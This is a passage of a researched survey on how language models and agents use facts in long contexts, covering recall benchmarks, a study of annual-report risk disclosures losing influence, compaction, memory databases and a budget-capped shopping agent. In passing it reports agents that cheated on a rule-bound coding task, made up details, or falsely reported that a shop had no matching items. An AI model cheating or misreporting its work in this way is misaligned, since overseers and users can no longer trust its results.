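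Haznitrama and colleagues accept that a model given the full history doesn't need to remember it, but argue that the tasks still test the other half of working memory, which is selecting and updating information to reach a goal. Their human results on the box task fit this. Volunteers scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves, so most of their difficulty was in remembering. Card sorting changes less when given to a model, because the current rule never appears in the text, and people and models both have to infer it.

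Broad conclusions about a model are harder to justify from any one of these tests. Psychologists treat backward span or card sorting as a sign of a wider ability partly because people's scores on related tests tend to rise and fall together. Hou and colleagues checked whether the usual groupings, such as working memory and cognitive control, helped predict the scores of model families left out of the analysis. The usual groupings did not predict those scores reliably better than random groupings of the same size. So a poor card-sorting score is evidence about tasks much like card sorting and does not justify diagnosing a general lack of "executive function".

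A low score may not reflect the ability that the test targets. In the n-back test by Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, one version of Qwen3-30B scored exactly zero when it had all the letters in its context, but 85% when it had to answer from a few notes instead. The model could therefore compare letters, and most likely it misunderstood how to answer.

### Agents that can write notes

An agent can reason before answering, write a running total to a file, or reverse a list with a line of code. If the furnishing agent had kept a note reading "$1,045 left, delivery included", it could have checked the price of the chairs with one lookup and one comparison. The weak scores of 2024 are therefore not a firm limit on what an agent with the same model could do, provided it kept the right notes and used them.

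The experiments only partly support note-taking as a remedy. Haznitrama and colleagues found that hints and note-taking brought mixed gains. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the previous total before each update. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Keeping only the most recent turns in context worked better because it removed old errors, but it depended on the model needing nothing from earlier turns except the latest total. The same method would have removed the spending cap from the furnishing agent's context long before step 43.

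Wang, Tomlin and colleagues made models answer using at most four short notes the models had written themselves. GPT-5.4 got 9.5 of 10 factual questions about a passage right, compared with 10 when it had the text, but its score on a test of spotting repeated words fell from 100 to 19. The researchers prompted the models to imitate a person's limited memory and accept losing some information, so an agent trying to do its best would probably lose less. It would still have to decide what to write down before knowing what it would need. The note about the remaining budget is only useful if the agent realized, when it read the brief at step 3, that delivery counted toward the cap.

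## Experiments that lengthen the text while the needed facts stay in place

The furnishing agent read its spending cap at step 3 and bought the chairs at step 43. By then its context had filled with shop pages unrelated to the cap. Researchers can measure the effect of such text by keeping a task and its facts the same, adding irrelevant material, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

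### Recall tests and current scores

In the simplest recall test, a model must answer a question about one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long document. Because leading models rarely fail this, developers now report harder versions. In OpenAI's MRCR test, the model reads a long conversation in which the user asks for the same thing several times, such as a poem about tapirs. The model must then reproduce one of the replies, such as the sixth. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores for the version with eight such replies. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%.

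GraphWalks tests whether a model can also combine what it finds. It fills the context with a list of links between the nodes of a network. The "parents" questions ask which nodes link directly to a given node. The breadth-first search questions ask which nodes lie a certain number of links away, so the model has to use the results of one lookup to make the next. Agentpedia, a secondary site, gives scores from Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. With a million tokens of context, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the parents questions but 79.4 on the search questions. Its search score was 91.1 at 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.8's search score fell from 85.9 at 256,000 tokens to 68.1 at a million.

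The best models can find facts almost perfectly anywhere in the context window. They are less good at chaining facts together, though that is improving too. The Claude scores date from June 2026, before versions 5.1 and 5.2. In both tests, however, the question specifies exactly what to look for.

A 2023 study, *Lost in the Middle*, showed that language models tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long context, but some newer models no longer do. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 facts about drugs, enough to fill 97.5% of its 200,000-token window. It answered every lookup question correctly, including those about facts in the middle of the context and facts chosen to be easy to confuse. The researchers had expected it to fail and were proposing a rival way to store facts, so they had no incentive to overstate its performance. Their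 questions named the exact drug and target, which made the facts easier to find than a passage on a general topic. When questions required chaining several facts together, answering from the context succeeded only 31.6% of the time.

The effect persists in some models. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Balzac's novels and asked some questions that needed only a stated fact and others that needed an inference. With its context window full, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answered 68% of the stated-fact questions and 48% of the inference questions correctly. Across all lengths, it did worst on facts in the middle of the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another small commercial model, scored 99% and 98% with a window more than five times as large. Telling GPT-5-mini not to make anything up lowered its recall with a full window from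 89% to 72%, because it more often declined to give answers that were in the text.

### Reciting the evidence and still getting the answer wrong

A low score on a long text could mean that the model didn't find the facts. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, put the evidence at the start, and inserted up to about 30,000 tokens of essays before the question. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programming tasks, and adding up three of 50 listed numbers. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

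When essays lengthened the text to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, about as many as without the essays. But its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower.

The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then blocked attention to the inserted tokens, so that the model could use only the evidence and the question, as in the short version. The only remaining difference was that the evidence was up to 30,000 positions further from the question.

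| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, short | Llama, 30,000 blocked tokens | Mistral 7B, short | Mistral, 30,000 blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Short programs | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The distance between the evidence and the question was only part of the cause. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral when the blank spaces came before the evidence, leaving it right next to the question. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly calculated that a variable was 100, then wrote that it couldn't add 46 because the variable's value was unknown.

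Du and colleagues connect the drop to earlier findings that training leaves models biased toward certain positions in the text. If so, better training on long texts should reduce the drop, and it was mostly smaller in larger models. With 30,000 blank spaces inserted, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the numbers perfectly. GPT-4o lost seven points on school mathematics and one to three on the other two tasks, while Gemini gained six points on mathematics.

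The results for the third commercial model, from Anthropic, are hard to use. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 82% to 15%, far more than any other model's in that test. Its scores for adding numbers and for programming are identical to the last digit at every length, which suggests a copying error, and the paper calls the model Claude 3.7 in the text and Claude 3.5 in the table. The researchers did not run the recitation test on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite. The evidence that accuracy falls "despite perfect retrieval" therefore comes from two open models with seven and eight billion parameters.

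A simple remedy was to have the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt that contained only the recitation. When the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o had lost less accuracy and improved by at most four points on questions about long collections of documents.

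### Other reasons for a wrong answer

A model may answer wrongly even when it uses the evidence, for example because the evidence is too weak to overcome a bias toward answering "no". Sainath's *When Long Contexts Break Logic* separates the evidence's effect from such a bias by using a control prompt with the same format and length but without the content of the evidence. The difference between the answers to the two prompts measures the evidence's effect. In three small open models, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 families, many apparent failures of logic came from a badly placed threshold between yes and no. Moving the threshold raised accuracy to between 83% and 93% on several kinds of inference. The right correction depended on where the evidence appeared in the text, so no single adjustment would work for every document.

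Other comparisons change more than the length. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) gave models 64,000 tokens of code that included the files they needed, and asked for a repair in a single attempt. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B fixed 7% of the bugs, and GPT-5-nano fixed none. When GPT-5-nano could work step by step as an agent, it fixed up to 31% of a sample of 100 bugs, and successful runs usually stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens.

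Length is only one possible reason for that difference. The agent could look at files and act on what it found, while the single attempt also had to be in exactly the right format. Some repairs failed because they had malformed headers or named the wrong file. Harder bugs also lead to longer runs, which could explain why longer runs failed more often. Both models are small, so the result is a poor guide to what leading models can do with 64,000 tokens of code.

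### One risk disclosure in twelve annual reports

All of these tests have a right answer, but a judgment such as whether to sell a share depends on how much weight each fact gets. A model could find a fact and give it no weight. Liu and Liu (2026) measured this weight directly in *Reading Is Not Using*.

The researchers condensed the annual reports (10-K filings) of twelve US companies into one short document each. They added a paragraph to each document about a financial risk, with amounts that could be checked. The paragraph might state how close the company was to breaching a condition of its loans, or what it had to pay to settle a lawsuit. They discarded any risk that would have required changes elsewhere in the filing to stay consistent. They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length to go in the same place.

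The model then had to choose between buying, holding and selling. For open models, Liu and Liu read off the probability the model gave to each option, so random sampling played no part. The influence of the disclosure at length $\ell$ is

$$\text{Use}(\ell) = D(T,\ell) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} D(N_m,\ell),$$

where $D$ is the probability of "sell", $T$ is the document with the disclosure and $N_1$ to $N_5$ are the neutral versions. If a model gave "sell" 34% with the disclosure and an average of 31% without it, the influence would be three percentage points.

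The experiment lengthened the documents to as much as 128,000 tokens by adding accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company. The facts about the company stayed the same, so there was no reason for the disclosure to matter less. Comparing a short excerpt with a full report would be a weaker test, because the full report contains other facts that might justify a different judgment.

They tested recall in a separate call, asking what the filing said about the risk and checking the answer against a key. If they had asked this first and then requested a recommendation in the same conversation, the question could have drawn the model's attention to the risk, as the owner's question did for the spending cap.

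Inserting any paragraph shifts a model's output a little. Liu and Liu measured this noise by inserting ten irrelevant paragraphs per company, one at a time, and calculating each one's influence in the same way. They counted an effect as real only if it stood out from the effects of these irrelevant paragraphs.

### Influence fades while recall stays intact

The main model was the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has not been further trained to act as an assistant. In documents of 2,000 tokens, the disclosure raised the probability of "sell" by 3.2 points. At 8,000 tokens, the effect was 0.5 points when the added text came before the filing, and barely distinguishable from noise when it came after the filing. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the disclosure had no more influence than an irrelevant paragraph.

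Yet the model recalled the disclosure correctly for all twelve companies at every length, and never reported one that wasn't there. The wording of the decision doesn't explain the result either, because the disclosure's influence still fell as the text grew, from 4.9 points to 0.6, when Liu and Liu asked instead whether a credit downgrade was likely.

They also wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from almost harmless to near default. At 2,000 tokens, the probability of "sell" was 23 points higher for the worst version than for the mildest. At 128,000 tokens, the difference was only four points. Given two versions at that length, the model still put them in the right order 79% of the time, compared with 93% in the short documents. An investor using it would get warnings that were roughly right about which risks were worse but far too weak to act on.

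Nobody knows how much these disclosures ought to raise the probability of "sell", and 3.2 points may be too much or too little. But the facts about the company were the same at every length, so the disclosures should have had the same effect at every length. They had an effect at 2,000 tokens and none at 128,000, so the model gave them the wrong weight in at least one of those cases.

Some of the shrinkage could arise because the same evidence moves a probability less when it starts near zero. Liu and Liu report that the added text made the models modestly more optimistic. Suppose it lowered the probability of "sell" without the disclosure from 30% to 5%. Evidence that would have moved the probability from 30% to 33.2% would then move it from 5% to only about 5.8%, even if the model gave the evidence the same weight. This can't easily explain the whole result, because it would also shrink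 the effects of the irrelevant paragraphs, and the disclosure's effect no longer stood out even from those.

### Stronger models lose less

Liu and Liu repeated the experiment with other models. They could not see the internal probabilities of qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, so they asked it for the chance that the company would default within twelve months.

| Model | Influence at 2,000 tokens (points) | At 32,000 tokens | At 128,000 tokens |
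|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, base version | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4.7 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 16.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| qwen3.8-max (chance of default) | 6.1 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The paper concludes that more capable models postpone the loss but do not escape it. "Postpone" does not quite fit Qwen3.5-27B, which had lost three quarters of its initial response to the disclosure by 8,000 tokens. The rest then held steady, and at 128,000 tokens the disclosure still influenced it about as much as it influenced the 9B model in a short document.

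The evidence of a gap is weakest for qwen3.8-max, the model closest to the frontier. Its response roughly halved, but with only twelve companies, a fall that large would occur by chance about one time in five. At 128,000 tokens the effect was still above zero but no longer clearly distinguishable from noise. The model's recall barely changed, and it kept 88% of its range between the mildest and the worst disclosures, whereas the 9B model kept less than a fifth. These figures are consistent with either a moderate loss of influence or almost none.

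Similar text interfered more than unrelated text. When the added material consisted of other companies' risk disclosures, bad news about the company raised the model's estimate of default by 3.7 points at 2,000 tokens, compared with 5.5 points for unrelated text. At 8,000 tokens of similar text, the bad news lowered the estimate by 4.3 points. For an agent that handles many similar contracts or budgets, the similarity of the text may matter more than its length.

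Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model run at its lowest reasoning setting, also recalled less as the documents grew longer. It found the disclosure for all twelve companies in the short documents but for only seven at 32,000 tokens and above, so failed retrieval may explain part of the disclosure's lost influence.

The assistant version of Qwen3.5-9B distinguished mild from severe risks better than any other model in its family. But when the added text came before the filing, the disclosure made the model less likely to recommend selling, by three to five points at 8,000 tokens and above. When the added text came after the filing, the disclosure made it more likely to do so. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this result, which is awkward for them because companies deploy assistant versions rather than base models.

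### Total length and distance

For the main model, the total amount of text seems to matter more than the distance between the disclosure and the decision. With 8,000 tokens in total, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the decision made practically no difference to its influence. With the disclosure kept 1,000 tokens before the decision, raising the total from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered the disclosure's influence by 0.8 points.

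This agrees with one result from Du and colleagues, whose models did worse even when the evidence was right next to the question. It fits less well with their blocking experiment, in which distance alone hurt performance. The two studies used different models, and one tested much longer distances than the other, so both results may be right.

Repeating the disclosure helped only a little. Four copies in a 128,000-token document had less than a third of the influence of one copy in a 2,000-token document.

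### Disclosures from real filings

The researchers wrote the twelve disclosures themselves, and real ones might work differently, so they took twenty other filings, published after the models' training data ended, and chose one real disclosure in each. They compared each filing with a version that had a neutral paragraph in place of the disclosure. In both versions, they deleted sentences elsewhere that repeated the disclosure's amounts.

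In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, the real disclosures raised Qwen3.5-27B's probability of "sell" by an average of 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 7.9. For the sixteen disclosures that were clearly bad news, the average was 4.2 points, and the interval just excluded zero. In the complete filings, the average effect was 0.0, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.3, though the model still recalled all twenty disclosures.

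Length may not be the only reason for the fall to zero, because a complete filing also contains much more information about the company. A careful analyst who has read the accounts may rightly give one paragraph less weight than someone who has seen only the page around it. The constructed documents are better evidence of the effect of length because they rule out that explanation. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not respond to the real disclosures even in short excerpts, so the test could not show a loss of influence in that model.

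### How the disclosure reaches the decision

Because Liu and Liu could inspect the open models, they looked for where the disclosure was lost. They found its content at the point where the model had read it, about as clearly in long documents as in short ones, so the model had evidently taken it in. At the point where the model made its decision, they found no trace specific to the disclosure, even in short documents where it clearly affected the recommendation. The model therefore probably retrieves the content from elsewhere when it decides.

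Some of Qwen3.5's layers use ordinary attention, which can look up any earlier token. Others keep a running summary of fixed size and update it with every token. As the text gets longer, more facts have to fit in that summary.

To test the summary, the researchers let the model read a document with the disclosure and a matching one without it, up to the end of that paragraph. They then swapped the two running summaries, left the rest of the model's memory unchanged and let it continue. Replacing the summary after the model had read the disclosure removed about 65% of the disclosure's influence. Inserting the summary from the document with the disclosure when the model had read the other document produced 44% of that influence. In a separate test, blocking all attention to the disclosure removed 44% to 48% of its influence. These shares need not add up to 100%, because the summary and attention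 affect each other.

Both routes carry the disclosure to the decision, but the reason they carry less of it in long documents is less certain. The researchers swapped the summaries only in 2,000-token documents, where the disclosure's influence was still intact. They also found that the attention heads that attended most to the disclosure almost stopped attending to it in full-length documents. A crowded summary would explain many of the results, but Liu and Liu say that confirming this would require varying the summary's capacity.

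Influence also faded in Llama and Gemma, which belong to different model families, so the gap does not depend on Qwen's design. However, the explanation based on a running summary may be specific to that design, and many leading models may not have such a summary.

### Changing the steps before the decision

If the disclosure is in the text and the model can recall it, a different workflow might give it more influence. Liu and Liu tried several on the main model:

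| What happens before the decision | Influence at 2,000 tokens (points) | At 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the document | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| It then states the facts about the risk | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| It then sees a second copy of the paragraph | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| It works from its own summaries instead | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The successful method was to ask the model what the filing said about the risk and put its answer, in a short structured form, directly before the request for a recommendation. The full filing stayed in the context. When the added text came after the filing instead of before it, the influence at 128,000 tokens was smaller, at 5.5 points. The method also worked on twelve complete filings into which the researchers had inserted their disclosures, producing an influence of 4.3 points. Reading those filings without the method produced no influence in the expected direction.

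A restatement written by the researchers worked as well at full length as the model's own, so a person or a database could supply it. One written by a weaker model recovered only about a quarter as much. A plain copy of the original paragraph did almost nothing, though it contained the same facts. The successful restatements differed from the copy in several ways at once, including wording and structure, so it is unclear from this experiment which differences mattered.

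The summaries failed because they almost always left out the disclosure. In this workflow the model took notes on each part of the document, within a fixed length limit, and then decided from the notes alone. The notes filled up with revenues and expenses, and many broke off mid-sentence. The disclosure was missing from all 24 sets of notes on the short documents and from 21 of 24 on the long ones. A more generous limit or better instructions might have kept it in, so this is evidence only against one crude way of summarizing.

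More reasoning did not help either, though Liu and Liu tested this only on qwen3.8-max, at three levels of effort. No level restored the disclosure's influence at 128,000 tokens, and at 2,000 tokens reasoning cut it from 5.5 points to between 0.7 and 1.9. This is surprising because written reasoning improved results on many of the short tests and, in the theory of Schnabel and colleagues, lets a model solve problems it could not otherwise solve. But those tasks had a correct answer, whereas here the model may have thought about the disclosure and reasonably concluded that it hardly changed the chance of default.

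The same doubt applies to the remedy. With the restatement, the disclosure's influence was 8.5 points, more than two and a half times its influence in a short document without one, so the restatement did more than restore the original weight and may have made the model overreact. Someone also has to know which fact to ask about. That is easy for the furnishing agent, whose workflow could require it to state the cap and the remaining budget before every order. But an annual report contains hundreds of facts that might matter, and a model that had to restate one of them before each recommendation might give it too much weight.

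### Distance from the frontier

Liu and Liu call their paper a very preliminary draft. Its main results come from twelve companies and from differences of a few percentage points, and as of August 2026 they had not released their materials and code. However, they fixed the main comparisons in advance, and the basic pattern appeared in three model families. Both make it less likely that the results are due to chance.

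The bigger uncertainty is whether the result applies to the best models. Most of the tested models are small. The open ones have at most 27 billion parameters, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024. None came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the longest documents filled only about an eighth of a million-token window. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced much stronger models in November, three months after the draft.

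The study's trend suggests that a disclosure would lose less influence on these models than it did on the 9B model, and perhaps very little in documents of 128,000 tokens. It is harder to guess how much influence it would keep at a million tokens, or among many similar disclosures. OpenAI writes that its previous models sometimes lost track of earlier constraints when a user added new instructions, and that GPT-6 Astra is better at keeping to those constraints. This claim concerns influence and not just recall, but OpenAI is describing its own product and gives no score.

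Testing the newest models would not cost much. Liu and Liu's method needs only several versions of the same document and a model that gives a number. One version for the disclosure, one for each of the five neutral paragraphs and one for each of the ten irrelevant ones make 192 documents across twelve companies. At 128,000 tokens each, that is about 25 million tokens of input, or roughly $200 at the listed price of Fable 5.2.

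## Experiments that change how information reaches the decision

Liu and Liu restored a disclosure's influence on a model's decision without changing the model, by having it restate the disclosure just before deciding. The failure to use information in context may therefore come partly from the workflow. Researchers can test how much by keeping the model fixed and changing what the software shows it. If the failures go away, the agent only needed a better workflow. If the agent still chooses badly when shown the right fact directly, the problem is more likely in the model.

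### Ways to keep a context short

The simplest method is to clear old tool results. The software deletes the text of pages and files the agent opened long ago and leaves a short placeholder. The agent can still see which ones it opened, so it can open them again.

Another method, called compaction, is to summarize the history. When the context reaches a set length, the software asks the model for a summary, discards the conversation and starts a new one from the summary. The next summary covers the previous summary plus the newer work. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents now use compaction routinely, well before the context window is full.

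An agent can also keep notes in a file or database outside the context. The software may search them once per user message or before every action. Searching before every action can retrieve facts the agent recorded only a few steps earlier.

An agent can split a large job among sub-agents, each with its own short context. Each sub-agent returns only its result, which keeps the main agent's context short, but the sub-agent has only the information the main agent passed to it. An agent can also write a program that calls the tools and filters their output. For example, a search through 200 products might add three matches to the context instead of 200 descriptions.

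All these methods leave something out, so they can cause errors as well as prevent them. Some are easy to repair. For example, an agent that needs a cleared page sees the placeholder and reopens it. But a summary that omits a rule contains no sign of the omission, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) lists this among the main weaknesses of summaries.

### LOCA-bench: the same instructions with more records

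*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gives agents the same instructions in larger and larger environments. In one task, the agent collects exam details from a course website and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers can enlarge this environment by adding courses, announcements and irrelevant messages. They measure size by the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see all the relevant records. Each of the 15 tasks has five versions, which makes 75 runs per size, and a script checks the final result.

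| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

The models made mistakes in large environments that they rarely made in small ones. One agent had to find certain items in a shop with more than 200 products. It read the first 100, found no match and reported that the shop had none. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

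Factors other than length explain part of the decline. More courses usually mean more exams to enter, so by the $p^n$ formula even an agent that handled every record equally well would fail more often. Claude Opus 4.5 also has a window of only 200,000 tokens, so in the longest runs the software had to drop the oldest text from the model's context. These models are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

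At 128,000 tokens, the researchers kept the models and tried different workflows:

| Workflow | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Clearing old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Summarizing the history | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Showing how much space is left | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Notes in files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
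| Programs that call the tools | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

One run accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so the small differences mean little. Clearing and summarizing also had little chance to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini, because these methods started only at 200,000 tokens and the average full-history run was 141,000 tokens long for GPT-5.2 and 101,000 for Gemini.

Programs gave the most consistent gains. They also raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the method. A program can go through every page of a catalog instead of stopping after the first 100 products. But a wrong filter in the program can hide the records that would have revealed the mistake.

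Running Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's general agent software, which offers sub-agents, lowered its score to 26.7%. In some runs the model launched many sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself in a fuller context, and it made up some of the details. Notes in files helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini but not DeepSeek. A workflow's value therefore depends on how well the model uses it, so it is hard to attribute the gap wholly to the workflow or to the model.

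### When the facts no longer fit

*Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) tested what happens when a model can no longer see facts it needs. A user planning a trip stated five requirements early in a six-turn conversation and asked for all of them at the end. The software showed the model only the last four messages. Four models, from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.5, recalled none of the five requirements in any run. Telling them that older messages disappear didn't help.

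The test's design guaranteed that zero, because the requirements were no longer in the text. In a separate simulation without a language model, the researchers varied the window from one to six turns and spread the facts over different numbers of turns. The task failed exactly when the facts spanned more turns than the window did.

Restating all the requirements at the end of every reply solved the problem completely. A searchable database never lost a fact, but its averages were lower, between 3.6 and 4.8 out of five. The models couldn't see what they had already saved, so they saved some requirements up to four times in different words. At the end they searched once and received at most eight entries, and duplicates took up some of those places. In every run, the models listed exactly the requirements the search returned. When the software rejected near-duplicates, the averages rose to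 between 4.8 and 5.0.

The fault here was entirely in how the agent saved and searched, but the final question required only recall. The database was also cheaper than restating in long conversations. Over 25 turns, restating cost 23% to 58% more than having no memory, while the database without duplicates cost at most 26% more.

A second experiment tested lookups before every action. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini sorted 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates, and recognized only about five of the 12 duplicates on their own. When the software checked the database before each investigation, they repeated none. When lookups were too slow to fit a fixed time limit, they repeated about seven. A single lookup at the start of each turn cut this to about half an investigation on average, so checking at every step added little in this test. (Khan develops the database they used.)

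### Short contexts and the instructions they keep

Belcak and colleagues argue that agents don't need long contexts. On six benchmarks of multi-step work, they compared keeping the full history with summarizing it whenever the context reached a threshold between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Summarizing changed Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4.

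The agent then had to start a new context after every action, carrying over only a written description of the current state of the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, Opus's success rate went from 70.0% to 70.2% and Sol's from 84.4% to 82.4%. The longest context in a typical run was only about 8,000 tokens.

Storing long documents as files and letting the agent search them raised Opus's score from 65% to 84% and Sol's from 82% to 83% on a test with about 100,000 tokens of documents per question. The largest gains came on tests that hide facts in long texts, but those results are less informative for Opus because some of the texts were longer than its context window.

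This is good evidence that agents can do such jobs with short contexts, but most of the jobs were not very long. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical full history was 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for Sol, so at the highest threshold a typical run never needed a summary. Weaker models' scores also dropped more. Qwen 3 Coder Next's score fell from 53.0% to 3.6% at the tightest limit, mostly because its wordy output left little room for work between summaries.

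Their software also copied the original task word for word into every new context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the summary replaces everything, including the original instructions. The threshold for summarizing varied from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both have million-token windows, and their scores barely changed, even though GPT-5.4 summarized its work many times in some runs.

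The summaries preserved the rules much less well. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program under three rules. It may not copy the original, use the internet or base its version on the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules and the tenth about two, although the software had instructed the model to keep constraints. Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7.

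This didn't show in the scores because the agent's code remained on disk, where the agent could reread it, while the rules had been only in the conversation. The missing rules don't explain why some agents cheated, since in these runs the cheating began before the first summary.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users gave instructions along the way. Summaries omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A summary is therefore more likely to drop an instruction like "don't touch the payment code" than a request for a new button.

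Developers now train models to write better summaries. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the model learns to do the task and summarize it in the same training runs. One difficulty, described in *RECAP* (2026), is that the reward for finishing the task only indirectly shows whether a particular summary was good, because many later actions also affect the result. As this training spreads, managing context becomes partly an ability of the model.

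### Stored facts compared with the whole conversation

*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) measured what an assistant loses when it stores a database of facts instead of past conversations. A small model, GPT-5-nano, extracted short facts from each conversation. GPT-5-mini then answered each question using either the whole conversation or the 20 facts closest to the question.

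| Test | Stored facts | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval (about 100,000 tokens) | 49.0% | 82.4% |
| LoCoMo (about 16,000 tokens) | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| PersonaMem v2 (about 23,000 tokens) | 62.5% | 69.8% |

The gap was smallest on PersonaMem, whose questions are mainly about stable preferences and habits. Stored facts worked less well for dates and changes. For example, one user had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the database still held the old number.

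For a conversation of about 100,000 tokens, extracting the facts cost 4 cents once, and each question then cost about 0.1 cents. Using the whole conversation cost 2.7 cents for the first question and 0.4 cents for each later one. Stored facts became cheaper at around ten questions and were 26% cheaper at 20. That saves about 2.5 cents per user, which seems too little to justify getting a third more of the questions wrong, unless the questions are simple or the volume is enormous.

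The study covers one basic memory system, and better ones might lose less. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) also reports that systems that extract facts can do worse than searching the original conversation. It locates the loss by giving the model the right stored records directly, so any remaining shortfall relative to the original text comes from what the system did not record.

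### A 200-step job run three ways

Suppose the furnishing agent gets a larger job of 200 steps, each adding 1,500 tokens. At step 3 it reads that it can spend at most $40,000, including delivery, and must not buy from a supplier called Harlow. At step 61 it reads on a shop's page that the meeting table's power socket is on the left. At step 90 the owner writes that the meeting room must seat ten people instead of eight. At step 180 the agent buys chairs and cables for that room.

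One version of the agent keeps the full history. Another replaces its context with a 2,500-token summary every 25 steps. A third also clears its context every 25 steps, but keeps a form with fields for the cap, the money left, the owner's rules and the seats per room.

| Fact needed at step 180 | Full history | Summaries | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 cap | In the text, far back | Probably kept | Shown before every order |
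| No orders from Harlow | In the text, far back | May be gone | Kept word for word |
| Ten seats, not eight | Both numbers, with their order clear | Ten, if a summary included the change | Eight, if the agent forgot to update the form |
| Socket on the left | In the text, among many similar pages | Probably gone | Gone, as the form has no field for it |

Keeping the full history preserves all the text, but any one fact may have little influence among hundreds of similar ones. It also makes the agent process about 30 million tokens over the whole job, including rereading, compared with fewer than five million with summaries.

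By step 180 the agent has written seven summaries. If each has a 90% chance of keeping the ban on Harlow, the chance that the seventh still includes it is $0.9^7$, or 48%. Losing the detail about the missing socket matters less, because the agent can look at the table's page again, while the ban appears only in the owner's brief.

The form preserves the ban and lets the agent read the remaining budget from a single entry, but its entries can be wrong. If the agent records an order without its $300 delivery charge, every later step starts from a balance that is $300 too high, and the agent no longer has the original amounts to check it against.

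Belcak and colleagues suggest saving every message in a log that the agent can search. That works when the agent knows it is missing something, such as the position of the socket, but an agent that has forgotten the ban has no reason to search for "Harlow" before ordering. This may partly explain why saving the full history to a file didn't improve scores in Salle and colleagues' tests. A safer workflow would copy the owner's messages into every new context and use summaries only for the rest.

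### When the right fact is there and the choice is still poor

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that uses a remembered fact can still misuse it, for example by repeating a past strategy in conditions where it no longer works.

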